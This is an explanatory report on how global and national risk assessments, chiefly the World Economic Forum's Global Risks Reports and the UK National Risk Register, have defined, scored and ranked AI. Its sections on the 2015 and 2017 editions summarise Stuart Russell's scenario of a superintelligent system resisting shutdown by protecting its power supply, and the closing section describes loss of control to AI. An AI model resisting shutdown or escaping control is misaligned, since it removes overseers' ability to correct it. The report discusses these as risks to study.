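# How global and national risk assessments have classified and ranked artificial intelligence

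## What a multi-hazard risk assessment is and how it ranks risks

A multi-hazard risk assessment uses one method to compare many different dangers, such as floods, pandemics, cyber attacks and nuclear war. Governments, foundations and research groups publish them, as does the World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation that runs the yearly Davos meeting of political and business leaders. Readers use them to decide what to prepare for first. The practice is common among governments, and the OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) compared the official assessments of twenty of its member countries.

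Many of these documents now include artificial intelligence, but they treat it very differently. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The British government leaves AI off the grid on which it plots floods and pandemics, and covers it in a separate document without scores. These results are hard to interpret without knowing how the assessors reached them.

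Most methods start from the same idea of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes it from Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk as a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. Likelihood is the chance that an event happens within a stated period, and impact is how much harm it would do.

### From a list of dangers to a ranking

Assessors first choose a list of risks, and only the risks on that list can be ranked. The Forum gives its survey respondents 33 risks, each an event or condition that must threaten "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". British officials consult departments, scientists, industry and other outside experts. Their public register had 89 risks in 2023, and the 2026 edition has 95, of which eight are linked scenarios. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023)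 explains that the aim is a representative set of risks, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services.

Each entry then needs a definition, because "pandemic" could mean anything from a bad winter of flu to the Black Death. British officials define each risk by a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. According to government guidance in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), assessors without a common standard could end up comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The Forum uses a short description instead of a scenario. Its AI entry covers any negative consequence, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so it includes both a biased hiring tool and a global catastrophe.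 Two respondents can give that entry very different scores because they have different outcomes in mind, even if they agree on the facts.

The time horizon is the period over which assessors judge a risk. A danger with a 1% chance of striking in any given year has about a 2% chance of striking at least once over two years, 5% over five, 10% over ten and 63% over a century. A longer horizon also gives slow or new dangers time to develop. In the Forum's survey, AI rises from 30th on the shorter horizon to fifth on the longer one, the largest rise of any risk. The UK Government looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

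British departments then estimate how likely each scenario is. For a flood or an accident, they use data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, they consider the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They convert the resulting percentage into a score from 1 to 5. They also score impact on seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, essential services, the economy and the environment, and combine these scores into one number. The World Economic Forum instead asks respondents for a single severity score from 1 to 7. It asks about the "likely impact" of each risk and does not ask separately about likelihood in this question, so it is unclear whether a respondent who considers a risk severe but unlikely will give it a 7 or a lower score.

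Assessors then combine the scores and publish the results. The Forum takes a simple average of the scores for each risk and ranks the risks by it. The British government uses a risk matrix, a grid that places each risk by likelihood band and impact band. The public version is deliberately less precise for some risks. In 2023, officials grouped the most sensitive ones by theme and plotted the average for each group.

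Each of these steps requires judgement, so assessments can differ even for familiar hazards. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, from the Center for Security Studies (CSS) in Zurich, compared how nine European countries and the insurer Swiss Re had assessed electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. Although the countries face similar exposure to these hazards, their estimates of likelihood and impact differed noticeably. There is little reason to expect closer agreement about AI, because assessors have a much shorter record to work from.

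### Four families of assessment

Perception surveys collect opinions from many people. The best known is the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey, the basis of its yearly report for decision-makers in government and business. The 2026 edition used 1,302 responses gathered between 12 August and 22 September 2025. Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from government and international organisations. Of these respondents, 1,105 scored the severity of at least one risk. They need not be specialists in the risks they score, so the results are best read as a measure of concern among well-placed people. The Forum says the report does not offer predictions.

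For a second survey in the same report, the Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to pick, from a list of 34 risks, the five most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country in the next two years. Because the survey counts votes, a risk that everyone considered the sixth most serious would get none.

A national risk register is a government's published list of the most serious risks to its country, based on scenarios and usually scored for likelihood and impact. The British register, first published in 2008, is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), it is for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. This readership shapes the contents, because planners need to know how many hospital beds or generators a scenario calls for and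 have less use for a danger that nobody can yet describe in those terms.

Foundations and research institutes write narrative reports, in which experts explain a small number of very large dangers and propose remedies. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit that László Szombatfalvy founded in 2012, publishes the longest-running series among those considered here. Pamlin and Armstrong included AI in its 2015 report, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, and stated that their essential aim was to inspire action and dialogue. The latest edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025), covers five risks and narrows the AI entry to military decision-making. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research group at Oxford, likewise put AI on a short list with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change. Putting a danger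 on such a list is a strong statement about it, but the order of the chapters is not necessarily a ranking.

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting numerical judgements from people with relevant knowledge. Academic researchers run most of these studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, drew on 272 experts in 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk with one another, but not with other hazards such as floods and wars. Each participant spread 100 percentage points over five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who thinks a danger will probably be minor but could be catastrophic can put 90 points on "minor" and ten on "catastrophic", whereas the Forum's scale requires them to choose one number.

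### Events, chronic risks and risk drivers

Assessors have to classify a danger before they can score it. The British government distinguishes acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a discrete, time-bound event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous, long-term challenge that does gradual harm and can make acute risks worse. A third category, the risk driver, covers anything that raises the likelihood or impact of acute or chronic risks, whether or not it is listed as a risk itself.

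Climate change and floods show how the categories fit together. A flood is an event whose date and death toll can be recorded. Climate change is a chronic risk because it does gradual harm over decades, through rising seas and altered growing conditions. It is also a driver of other risks. The Cabinet Office explains in *Risk assessment methodology* that climate change can make the weather that causes floods and wildfires more frequent and more severe.

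Assessors classify climate change differently. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) lists it among its 26 risks. The World Economic Forum calls it a "structural force", a long-term shift that can change the speed, spread and scope of global risks but is not itself one of them, so it has no rank in the Forum's survey. Respondents rank extreme weather, which includes floods, first over ten years, so the absence of climate change from the ranking doesn't mean they are unconcerned about it.

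AI can count as an event, a chronic risk or a driver of other risks. A system that escapes human control and suddenly shuts down a power grid would be an event. Slow damage to employment, or to people's ability to tell true reports from false ones, looks like a chronic risk. When AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, it acts as a driver, and the harm falls under "cyber attack". The British government treats AI as both a chronic risk and a driver. It gives AI an entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and also requires officials to show how AI worsens the acute risks in the register. The Forum also covers AI in two places, with "technological acceleration" as a structural force and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a ranked risk.

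Whether an assessment treats AI as an event, a chronic risk or a driver of other risks largely determines whether AI receives a numerical score. For an event, officials can write a scenario and estimate its likelihood. For a chronic risk, the British government considers probabilistic scoring less effective and describes possible futures instead. Something treated only as a driver raises the scores of other risks but has no entry of its own.

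### Two invented risks

Suppose that, over the same five years, risk A has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and risk B has a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million. Expected harm is the likelihood multiplied by the harm, which gives the average toll if the same five years could happen over and over again:

- Risk A: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 expected deaths
- Risk B: 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths

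By this measure B is a thousand times worse than A, even though in 999 cases out of 1,000 it kills nobody.

A five-by-five matrix can reverse the order. On the British bands of 2023, risk A scores 4 for likelihood (10%) and 4 for impact (1,000 deaths), while risk B scores 1 for likelihood (0.1%) and 5 for impact (more than 1,000 deaths). Multiplying the scores gives 16 for A and 5 for B, which puts A well ahead.

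The top band has no ceiling, so 1,001 deaths and 100 million deaths get the same score, and most of B's harm doesn't count. (The lower bands rise roughly fivefold at each step, and if they went on rising at that rate, 100 million deaths would score 12.) This design is reasonable for British officials, who score mainly domestic harm in a country of about 70 million people and want to know which emergencies to prepare for. It misleads readers who take the grid as a ranking of how much each danger matters to the world. Scoring severity alone would put B first again, but would ignore likelihood.

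Expected harm is also hard to rely on for B, because it depends on a very small probability that nobody can check against experience. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is the calculated figure times the chance that the argument is right, plus the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong times the chance that it is wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation for B contains a serious mistake, and the true likelihood in that case is 10%, the total becomes 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%, and expected deaths double to roughly 200,000. The same allowance for error would change nothing for A, because its likelihood is already 10%. Estimates of an AI catastrophe usually resemble B much more than A, with a huge toll and no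 past cases to count.

The main assessments differ on nearly every one of these choices:

| Assessment | Begun | Method | Time horizon | AI's first separate entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Risks Report*, World Economic Forum | 2006 | Survey of perception, severity from 1 to 7 | Two and ten years | 2024 |
| *National Risk Register*, UK Government | 2008 | Scenarios on a risk matrix | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | No scored entry |
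| *Chronic Risks Analysis*, UK Government | 2025 | Descriptions of possible futures, without scores | Medium to long term | 2025 |
| Reports of the Global Challenges Foundation | 2012 | Narrative chapters by experts | Differs by edition | By 2015 |
| Expert elicitations | Separate studies | Numerical judgements | Set by each study | Differs by study |

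## Artificial intelligence in the World Economic Forum's reports before 2024

The World Economic Forum began its work on global risks in 2005 and issued its first report in 2006. Klaus Schwab, its founder, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2015* (2015) that the aim was to create a shared understanding of the most pressing dangers and of how they connect. Through 2023 AI had no entry of its own in these reports. Respondents who worried about it could show this in the ranking only through a broader category, which the Forum redrew several times:

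| Editions | Where AI belonged | Result in the main rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2014 | No ranked entry | None |
| 2015 | "Massive and widespread misuse of technologies" | Outside the top ten of 28 risks for likelihood and for impact |
| 2016–2022 | "Adverse consequences of technological advances", with small changes of name | Outside the top ten for likelihood and impact, and for severity in 2022 |
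| 2023 | "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies" | Outside the top ten over two years and over ten |

### Technology risks before AI

The World Economic Forum began with scenarios, including one about technology from 2006 in which the "elimination of privacy reduces social cohesion". The Forum treated it as a worst case with a likelihood below 1%. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) describes the scenario as an early example of worries that had since become common.

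Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, drew the most attention of any new technology in these years. *Nanotechnology risks assessed by the World Economic Forum*, an article on the trade site Nanowerk, describes the Forum's concern that wider human exposure would make any accident more severe, which the Forum weighed against the opportunities. In the Forum's *Global Risks 2013* (2013), respondents scored "Unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology" and "Unforeseen consequences of new life science technologies" as separate risks, but AI had no such entry.

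### Two scores for every risk

The perception survey became the basis of the report in 2011. For the next decade, respondents answered two questions about each risk. In the 2015 edition, 896 respondents rated 28 risks from 1 to 7 on how likely each was to occur within ten years and how large its global impact would be if it did.

The Forum dropped any answer that rated only a risk's likelihood or only its impact. It then averaged each risk's likelihood and impact scores separately and plotted the risk on a chart with one average on each axis. It did not multiply or otherwise combine the two averages, so each edition had two rankings.

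A risk could rank very differently on the two lists. In 2015 respondents put weapons of mass destruction third for impact and second from last for likelihood. A single ranking could not have shown that they considered such weapons terrible but improbable.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the Forum kept changing the scales. The 2015 scales had labels only at their ends, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" for likelihood and from "low" to "high" for impact. For the 2017 edition, the Forum attached a probability to each of the seven likelihood answers and replaced the impact scale with five words: minimal, minor, moderate, severe and catastrophic. It warned readers not to compare the new impact scores with earlier ones. In *Global Risks 2018* and the *Global Risks Report 2019*, respondents scored both likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

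### AI as misused technology, 2015

AI entered the Forum's ranked list of risks in 2015 as one of four examples of "Massive and widespread misuse of technologies", alongside 3D printing, geo-engineering and synthetic biology. The definition required the misuse to cause human, environmental and economic damage. Respondents scored the entry as a whole, so they could not rate AI separately from the other technologies.

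The 2015 report also discussed AI in more detail in a chapter on how to govern emerging technologies, one of three "risks in focus" that the Forum chose for longer discussion that year. The chapter separated foreseen risks, such as leaks of dangerous substances or theft of a technology, from unforeseen ones that nobody could have anticipated when the technology was invented. It placed AI and synthetic biology among the fields most prone to unforeseen risks, and said that some of these risks could endanger the future of human life.

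A one-page box on AI gave the reasons. It cited a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner, with much more capable systems following within years or decades. It relied on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, who sees the core problem as aligning the goals of AI systems with human goals. People might be unable to stop a system much more capable than themselves from using every available resource to pursue a goal its designers had specified slightly wrongly. The box dismissed the film plot in which a machine becomes conscious and malicious. It also covered nearer problems: lasting unemployment, accidents with self-driving cars, weapons that choose their own targets, and a trading failure in 2012 that almost bankrupted the American firm Knight Capital.

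Most of these dangers do not fit well under "misuse". In Russell's scenario, well-meaning designers make a mistake. The Forum's ranked entry in 2015, read literally, therefore left out the gravest outcome that the Forum described that year. The Forum corrected this soon afterwards. The definition in the 2017 edition covers "intended or unintended adverse consequences of technological advances", with AI, geo-engineering and synthetic biology as examples. That edition notes that the only change to the list since the year before was the addition of one governance risk, so the broader entry dates from 2016 at the latest.

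### The 2017 survey of twelve technologies

For the 2017 edition, the Forum added a special module to its survey, which ran from 7 September to 15 October 2016. The module covered twelve emerging technologies separately, including "artificial intelligence and robotics", biotechnologies, geoengineering, blockchain, new computing technologies and energy storage. The Forum defined AI and robotics as machines that can substitute for humans, increasingly in tasks that involve thinking, multitasking and fine motor skills. It had 745 respondents after removing incomplete questionnaires. About 16% of them listed technology as their field of expertise, compared with 36% who listed economics.

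Respondents first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely each technology was to bring "significant benefits" within ten years and how likely it was to bring "severe negative consequences" in the same period. Across the twelve technologies, the average was 5.6 for benefits and 3.8 for negative consequences. The ratings did not measure how large the benefits or harm would be. According to a note by the Forum, 5.6 stood for a likelihood between 55% and 75%, and 3.8 for one between 25% and 45%. The Forum concluded that respondents were broadly optimistic.

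The note seems to round both averages down. An answer of 1 meant less than 5% and an answer of 7 meant more than 95%, leaving five answers for the range between. If the two bands in the note each correspond to one answer, then 3 meant 25% to 45%, 4 meant 45% to 55%, 5 meant 55% to 75%, and 6 meant 75% to 95%. An average of 3.8 is much closer to 4 than to 3, and 5.6 is slightly closer to 6 than to 5. On that reading, respondents thought benefits very likely and severe negative consequences about as likely as not. They still considered benefits more likely than harm, but they considered harm more likely than the Forum's summary suggests.

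AI and robotics stood out in three ways:

- **Benefits and harms together:** AI and robotics, biotechnologies and new computing technologies scored above average for both. Geoengineering had the lowest score for benefits and the fourth-highest for negative consequences.
- **Effect on other risks:** Respondents picked three technologies that would most worsen each of the Forum's five groups of risks. They named AI and robotics most often overall, and put it first for economic, geopolitical and technological risks.
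- **Governance:** More than 40% of respondents put AI and robotics among the three technologies that most needed better governance. If people had picked at random, each technology would have received 25%. Only biotechnologies also passed 40%.

The Forum pointed out that governments already regulated biotechnology closely, under a treaty with 196 parties, while most of the world regulated AI only lightly. AI is useful in so many fields that existing rules covered it piecemeal, through measures such as data laws and standards for industrial robots.

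When the Forum asked about AI by name in the module, respondents considered it the leading driver of several groups of risk. The main ranking from the same survey could not show this because it included AI only as one example in an entry, which reached neither top ten.

### Narrow systems and superintelligence in the 2017 edition

The 2017 edition also had a chapter on AI, written mainly by two Forum staff members. The chapter distinguished narrow AI, which solves specific problems within set limits, from artificial general intelligence, which would match human abilities and did not yet exist.

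The chapter's evidence of harm all came from narrow systems. Automated trading had contributed to sudden stock market crashes in 2010 and 2015, an experimental Twitter chatbot had to be taken down after it made offensive remarks, and search engines had returned racially biased results. The chapter warned that people could come to depend on decisions they could not explain, and that a bug tolerable in a phone app could be lethal in a weapon or a navigation system. Some experts wanted to run AI systems in a "sandbox", cut off from other systems, but the chapter noted that several commercial services already needed internet access to work.

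In a box on warfare, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy drew a lesson from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin of victory. A weapon built on that logic would treat winning by killing one opponent the same as winning by killing 1,000, and so would break the rule that force must be proportionate. Rickli also expected swarms of autonomous weapons to overwhelm defences, which would give an advantage to whoever attacked first.

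The report concluded that superintelligent systems, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "remain, for now, only a theoretical threat". Predictions of when general AI would arrive ranged from the 2030s to never, and the report considered it prudent, perhaps even a moral duty, to think through how to avoid an existential threat.

Russell contributed the most technical passage. He argued that a designer who gives a machine an objective will probably leave something out, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Switching the machine off may not work, because a superintelligent one would probably have protected its power supply. Russell proposed giving the machine the aim of serving people's true objective without telling it what that objective is. It would have to learn the objective from human behaviour, and its uncertainty could give it a reason to let people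 switch it off. He admitted that human behaviour is a poor guide, since people are irrational, inconsistent and different from one another.

The 2017 edition's discussion of AI went well beyond the Forum's own ranking, which had no way to record how seriously respondents took either kind of AI.

### What the grouped entry concealed, 2018 to 2023

The World Economic Forum's *The global risks report 2018, 13th edition* (2018) kept the grouped entry for the adverse consequences of technological advances in its survey, in which nearly 1,000 respondents scored 30 risks over ten years. When respondents named pairs of connected risks, they most often linked this entry to high unemployment, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Global Risks Report 2018* (2018). This suggests that many of them had automation in mind, though the entry's definition did not mention jobs.

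From 2018 to 2021, the group of technologies that included AI and geo-engineering appeared on the chart of likelihood and impact every year but never ranked in the top ten for either. Its position doesn't show how respondents rated AI alone, because they scored the group as a whole. This could hide large differences between the technologies. In the 2026 edition, the Forum scored AI separately from the other "frontier technologies", and AI ranked fifth over ten years while the others ranked 25th.

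Respondents to the 2021 edition's survey also estimated when each risk would become a critical threat, and they placed adverse technological advances among the leading threats five to ten years away. They considered the danger serious but distant, as respondents did again once AI had its own entry.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) dropped the likelihood score. The Forum collected responses for it between 8 September and 12 October 2021. Respondents now chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them by severity, defined as the potential to do the most damage worldwide within ten years. The Forum gave nine points for a first place, eight for a second, and so on, then added up the points. The survey had no question about likelihood, and the closest substitute was the question about timing, which remained from earlier surveys.

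The Forum explained only part of this change. It said that ranking risks, instead of rating each from 1 to 5, would let respondents answer "with more confidence". It did not explain in its technical notes why it stopped asking about likelihood.

Like the Forum's poll of business leaders, the new count gave no points to a risk that everyone placed just below the cut-off, which here meant tenth. Dropping likelihood also removed the distinction that had made weapons of mass destruction easy to interpret in 2015, and an AI catastrophe is hard to interpret for the same reason.

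The 2022 survey singled out AI only in a question about international cooperation. It listed AI among 15 areas, with autonomous weapons and bias as examples, and asked whether efforts to reduce the risk had not started, were at an early stage, were established or were effective. The reports did not list AI as a separate risk until 2024.

In 2023 the Forum renamed the group "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies" and began rating severity on the scale from 1 to 7 that it still uses. It had surveyed respondents for that year's report in September and October 2022, before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November.

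### How well the rankings predicted events

The Forum's one notable success came in 2007, when it ranked a collapse in asset prices first for impact and fifth for likelihood, and a financial crisis began the same year. But that ranking predates the perception survey, and the risk ranked most likely that year, a breakdown of critical information infrastructure, has not happened on a comparable scale.

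Infectious disease is a better test of the survey. In the January 2020 edition, the Forum's respondents ranked it tenth of 30 risks for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. They had answered the previous autumn, before the first known cases of Covid-19. A year later, it ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood.

Changes in the ranking of pandemics over time are more revealing than a single pandemic, which cannot prove that a low estimate of its likelihood was wrong. Pandemics ranked fourth for impact in 2007 and fifth in 2008, then dropped out of the top five for six years. They returned in second place in 2015, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, and had slipped to tenth by 2020. The damage a severe pandemic could do had not changed much over those years, but the amount of recent news about disease had. Some of the jump in 2021 surely reflected learning, since few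 people had expected governments to close whole economies.

The Forum had raised this problem itself in 2015, when it asked whether its results reflected the "availability heuristic", the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. To find out, it asked respondents to name their greatest concerns over 18 months and over ten years. The 18-month list was full of conflicts and political crises from recent headlines, while water shortages, climate change and food crises dominated the ten-year list. Asking about a longer period evidently helps people look past the news, although the likelihood and impact questions already covered ten years and the ranking of pandemics still followed events.

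Two studies have examined the record more broadly, with different results. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) used expert assessments from a Forum report to build a model in which one risk can trigger another, and fitted the model to historical data on when risks had materialised. It found that the experts' assessments forecast the overall probabilities of risks materialising almost perfectly, but that the experts could not separate the chance that a risk arises by itself from the chance that another risk triggers it. This is evidence that the scores contain information. But because the study used past events to set the model's parameters, it does not show that a reader could take the raw scores as forecasts.

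The preprint *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* covers the reports from 2006 to 2024 and is much less favourable. It compares the likelihoods in the reports with historical shocks and finds a consistent mismatch across most categories of risk. It also finds that the Forum's written analysis gave more weight to economic concerns, and less to social and environmental ones, than the survey answers did. The two studies can both be right, because a group of experts may correctly judge how often shocks happen overall but misjudge which ones will happen. The mismatch matters more to anyone interested in the rank of a single risk.

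Neither approach works well for the entry that contained AI, "Adverse consequences of technological advances". Researchers can check whether an asset crash or a pandemic happened because such events have dates, but this entry doesn't describe an event with a date. If biased search results and a brief stock market crash count, it happened every year. If it requires serious harm to several countries or industries, which is how the Forum defined a global risk, people could argue indefinitely over whether it had happened.

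## Artificial intelligence as a separate risk in the World Economic Forum's reports since 2024

For its 2024 edition, the Forum took AI out of the entry for frontier technologies and listed it separately as "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Its ranking has barely changed in three editions, with respondents placing it near the bottom of the list over two years and near the top over ten. The table's figures come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) and *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

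| Edition | Dates of the survey | Respondents | AI's rank, current year | AI's rank, two years | AI's rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 September to 9 October 2023 | 1,490 | No general AI entry | 29th of 34 | 6th of 34 |
| 2025 | 2 September to 18 October 2024 | More than 900 | 13th of 33 | 31st of 33 | 6th of 33 |
| 2026 | 12 August to 22 September 2025 | 1,302 | 8th of 33 | 30th of 33 | 5th of 33 |

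Although companies and individuals had adopted AI tools on a large scale over the previous year, AI slipped from 29th to 31st in the 2025 edition's two-year ranking. The World Economic Forum noted the drop and warned against complacency. The drop is weak evidence of a change in concern, because the number of respondents also fell by more than a third and the Forum removed one risk from its list. All three editions have ranked AI low over two years and high over ten, which is much firmer evidence of how respondents view the risk.

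### How the Forum produces the ranks

The Forum sends its perception survey to its network of business leaders, academics, officials and other decision-makers. For the 2026 edition, it received 1,564 responses and used 1,302. It dropped responses that were completed in under two minutes or gave only personal details, and it used browser cookies and internet addresses to remove duplicates.

The sample leans towards older people in rich countries. Of the respondents, 37% came from Europe, 19% from Northern America, 7% from Southern Asia, and about 6% each from Eastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. About 60% were men, and 52% were 50 or older. The Forum counts every response equally, without adjusting for these imbalances.

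All 1,302 respondents first chose, from a list of 33 risks, the one they thought "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". The Forum ranked the risks by the number of votes.

Respondents then scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum intends the score to reflect harm to populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. It describes only the two ends of the scale, so respondents decide for themselves what separates a 4 from a 5. In the averages from the 1,105 people who scored at least one risk, AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten.

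AI's average score was 3.50 for the two-year horizon and 5.28 for the ten-year horizon. About 24% of respondents gave it a 5 or higher for two years, and about 73% did for ten. The ranks fairly reflect this large difference.

Ranks can also make small differences look large. Over the ten-year horizon, geoeconomic confrontation (tariffs, sanctions and similar measures) ranked 19th, with an average score of 4.57 on a seven-point scale. Its average differed from AI's by only 0.71, yet 13 other risks fell between them. A modest change in how respondents score AI could therefore move it several places.

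The AI entry covers any harm from advances in AI, including generative AI, whether intended or not. The Forum lists examples for many other risks, such as ransomware and data theft under cyber insecurity, but not for AI, so respondents have to rely on their own ideas of what could go wrong.

### Why AI ranked both eighth and 30th

In the 2026 edition, AI ranked eighth for the current year but 30th over the next two years. The rankings differ, even though a crisis in 2026 would also fall within the two-year period, because the Forum counts the answers to the two questions differently.

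The ranking for the current year counts only each respondent's top choice, so it does not distinguish between people who considered AI the second most likely crisis and people who saw no danger in it. About 50 respondents, or 4%, chose AI. That put it in eighth place because votes were thinly spread beyond the leading risks. Geoeconomic confrontation received 18% and armed conflict between or within states 14%, but 23 of the 33 risks received 2% or less.

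In the two-year outlook, every respondent's score counts equally, so those who consider AI the greatest danger can raise the average only a little. For example, if 4% of respondents gave AI the maximum score of 7 and the rest gave it 3.35 on average, the overall average would be 3.50, the score AI actually received. Without the 4%, it would be 0.15 lower.

Online harms, such as harassment and cyber-bullying, show the opposite pattern to AI. Fewer than 1% of respondents considered them the likeliest global crisis of 2026, which put them 32nd of 33, but they ranked 12th over two years. Many respondents evidently consider online harms fairly serious but not the most urgent danger. AI worries fewer people in the short term, but a small group ranks it above every other risk.

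Another difference is that the current-year question asks about likelihood and the two-year question asks about severity. A respondent could therefore, without contradiction, expect an AI crisis in 2026 and think that it would do less damage than a war.

AI's eighth place is also uncertain. AI received 4% and the risks in ninth and tenth place received 3% each, and one percentage point is about 13 people. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on AI's 4% would be about one point either way. The rise from 13th in 2025 to eighth in 2026 may reflect growing concern, but it depends on the choices of a few dozen people.

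The 2024 edition has no comparable figure because its respondents could pick up to five risks for that year from a separate list of 20, which had no general entry for AI.

### The Forum's explanation of the 30th place

The World Economic Forum says AI may rank low over the two-year horizon because respondents see its dangers as still relatively distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict or misinformation.

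The survey suggests that respondents see the danger as distant. AI's average score rises by 1.78 points between the two horizons, and the share of respondents who expect a calm or stable outlook for technology falls from 32% over two years to 18% over ten. Some environmental risks follow a similar pattern. Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse ranks 26th over two years and second over ten, a rise of 24 places, compared with 25 for AI. Respondents appear to expect both dangers to build up over time. In 2024, when AI ranked 29th over two years and sixth over ten, the World Economic Forum thought that respondents probably had in mind its "systemic or even existential nature" as it spread through economies and political systems.

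The evidence that respondents count AI under other risks is mixed. The best support comes from the 2024 edition, in which 53% of respondents picked "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" as a risk for the current year, more than picked any other entry except extreme weather. In the same survey, the general AI entry ranked 29th among risks over the next two years. But respondents could pick five risks for the current year, and some may have been worried about misinformation whether or not AI produced it.

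Overlap with other risks cannot alone explain the results. Misinformation, cyber insecurity and armed conflict are on the list for both time horizons, so if respondents had simply counted AI under these entries, its score should have been low over ten years as well. Instead, it ranked fifth, one place below misinformation.

The two explanations fit together if respondents have different harms in mind for each horizon. The AI harms of the next two years, such as deepfakes and faster cyber attacks, mostly have their own entries. Some of the harms people fear over ten years do not, such as losing control of AI systems and being unable to easily regain it. Respondents who want to record that fear have to use the AI entry. The Forum did not ask which harms respondents had in mind, so the survey cannot confirm this. The Forum could test it by giving half of the respondents a definition of the AI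 entry that includes AI-made disinformation and cyber attacks, then checking whether that half gives AI a higher two-year score than the other half.

### AI's effects under other risks

At least four other entries on the Forum's list can include harm from AI, and all of them ranked far above the AI entry over two years:

| Entry in the 2026 edition | How AI can contribute | Rank, two years | Rank, ten years |
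|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | Realistic fake video, audio and text | 2nd | 4th |
| State-based armed conflict | Autonomous weapons, faster escalation | 5th | 12th |
| Cyber insecurity | Faster development of malicious software | 6th | 8th |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | Automation of jobs | 13th | 14th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | Any harm from AI | 30th | 5th |

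The Forum's definitions do little to separate these entries. The definition of unemployment includes "displacement due to automation", so a respondent who expects AI to destroy jobs could score that risk under unemployment, AI, or both. The definition of misinformation includes fabricated content without mentioning how people produce it. In its written analysis, though, the Forum treats AI as a major cause of misinformation. It reports that fabricated content circulated on social media during recent elections in the United States, India, Argentina and several other countries, and that AI could make such content more personal and persuasive.

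The Forum also showed each respondent ten randomly chosen risks and asked them to name up to five other risks that each one was likely to trigger. With 934 people answering, about 280 would have seen the AI entry. The Forum's maps of these connections leave out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents identified.

The Forum's map for AI links it to 13 other risks, including misinformation, cyber insecurity, unemployment, inequality, societal polarization, online harms, surveillance and crime. Armed conflict is not among them, even though the Forum gave it as one of two examples of risks under which respondents might already be counting AI. This does not disprove the Forum's explanation, because someone could regard autonomous weapons as part of modern war without thinking that AI triggers wars. But the respondents' answers support the explanation much better for misinformation than for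 armed conflict.

### The chapter "AI at large"

The Forum discusses AI in more depth in "AI at large", one of six thematic chapters in the 2026 edition. The 2024 edition covered AI at similar length, focusing on the concentration of the industry, inequality and military use. The 2025 edition dealt with AI mainly in chapters on political polarization and biotechnology.

The 2026 chapter describes what could go wrong by 2036, including some explicit worst cases, but gives no probabilities. It does not show what the survey's respondents had in mind when they ranked AI fifth.

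The first part describes a worst case for work, in which AI raises productivity and unemployment at the same time and economies become permanently "K-shaped", with some people growing richer while others fall behind. The World Economic Forum cites one forecast that employers worldwide will create 170 million jobs and cut 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Another suggests that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The Forum expects political trouble if many managers and professionals lose their jobs, because they have more influence than other workers and expect more security.

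The second part covers wider effects on society. Even if governments replaced lost wages with a basic income, people without work could lose their sense of purpose, and their skills could decline as they rely on AI for thinking and company. Convincing fakes could become so common that voters no longer agree on basic facts, and politicians could dismiss any real scandal as fake.

The Forum calls a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies" but discusses it in only a few paragraphs. It says people could hand over more and more functions to AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure until they have little influence over the economy, culture and government, even if AI improved only gradually. It adds that companies could stop understanding their own systems if they use AI agents to develop new ones.

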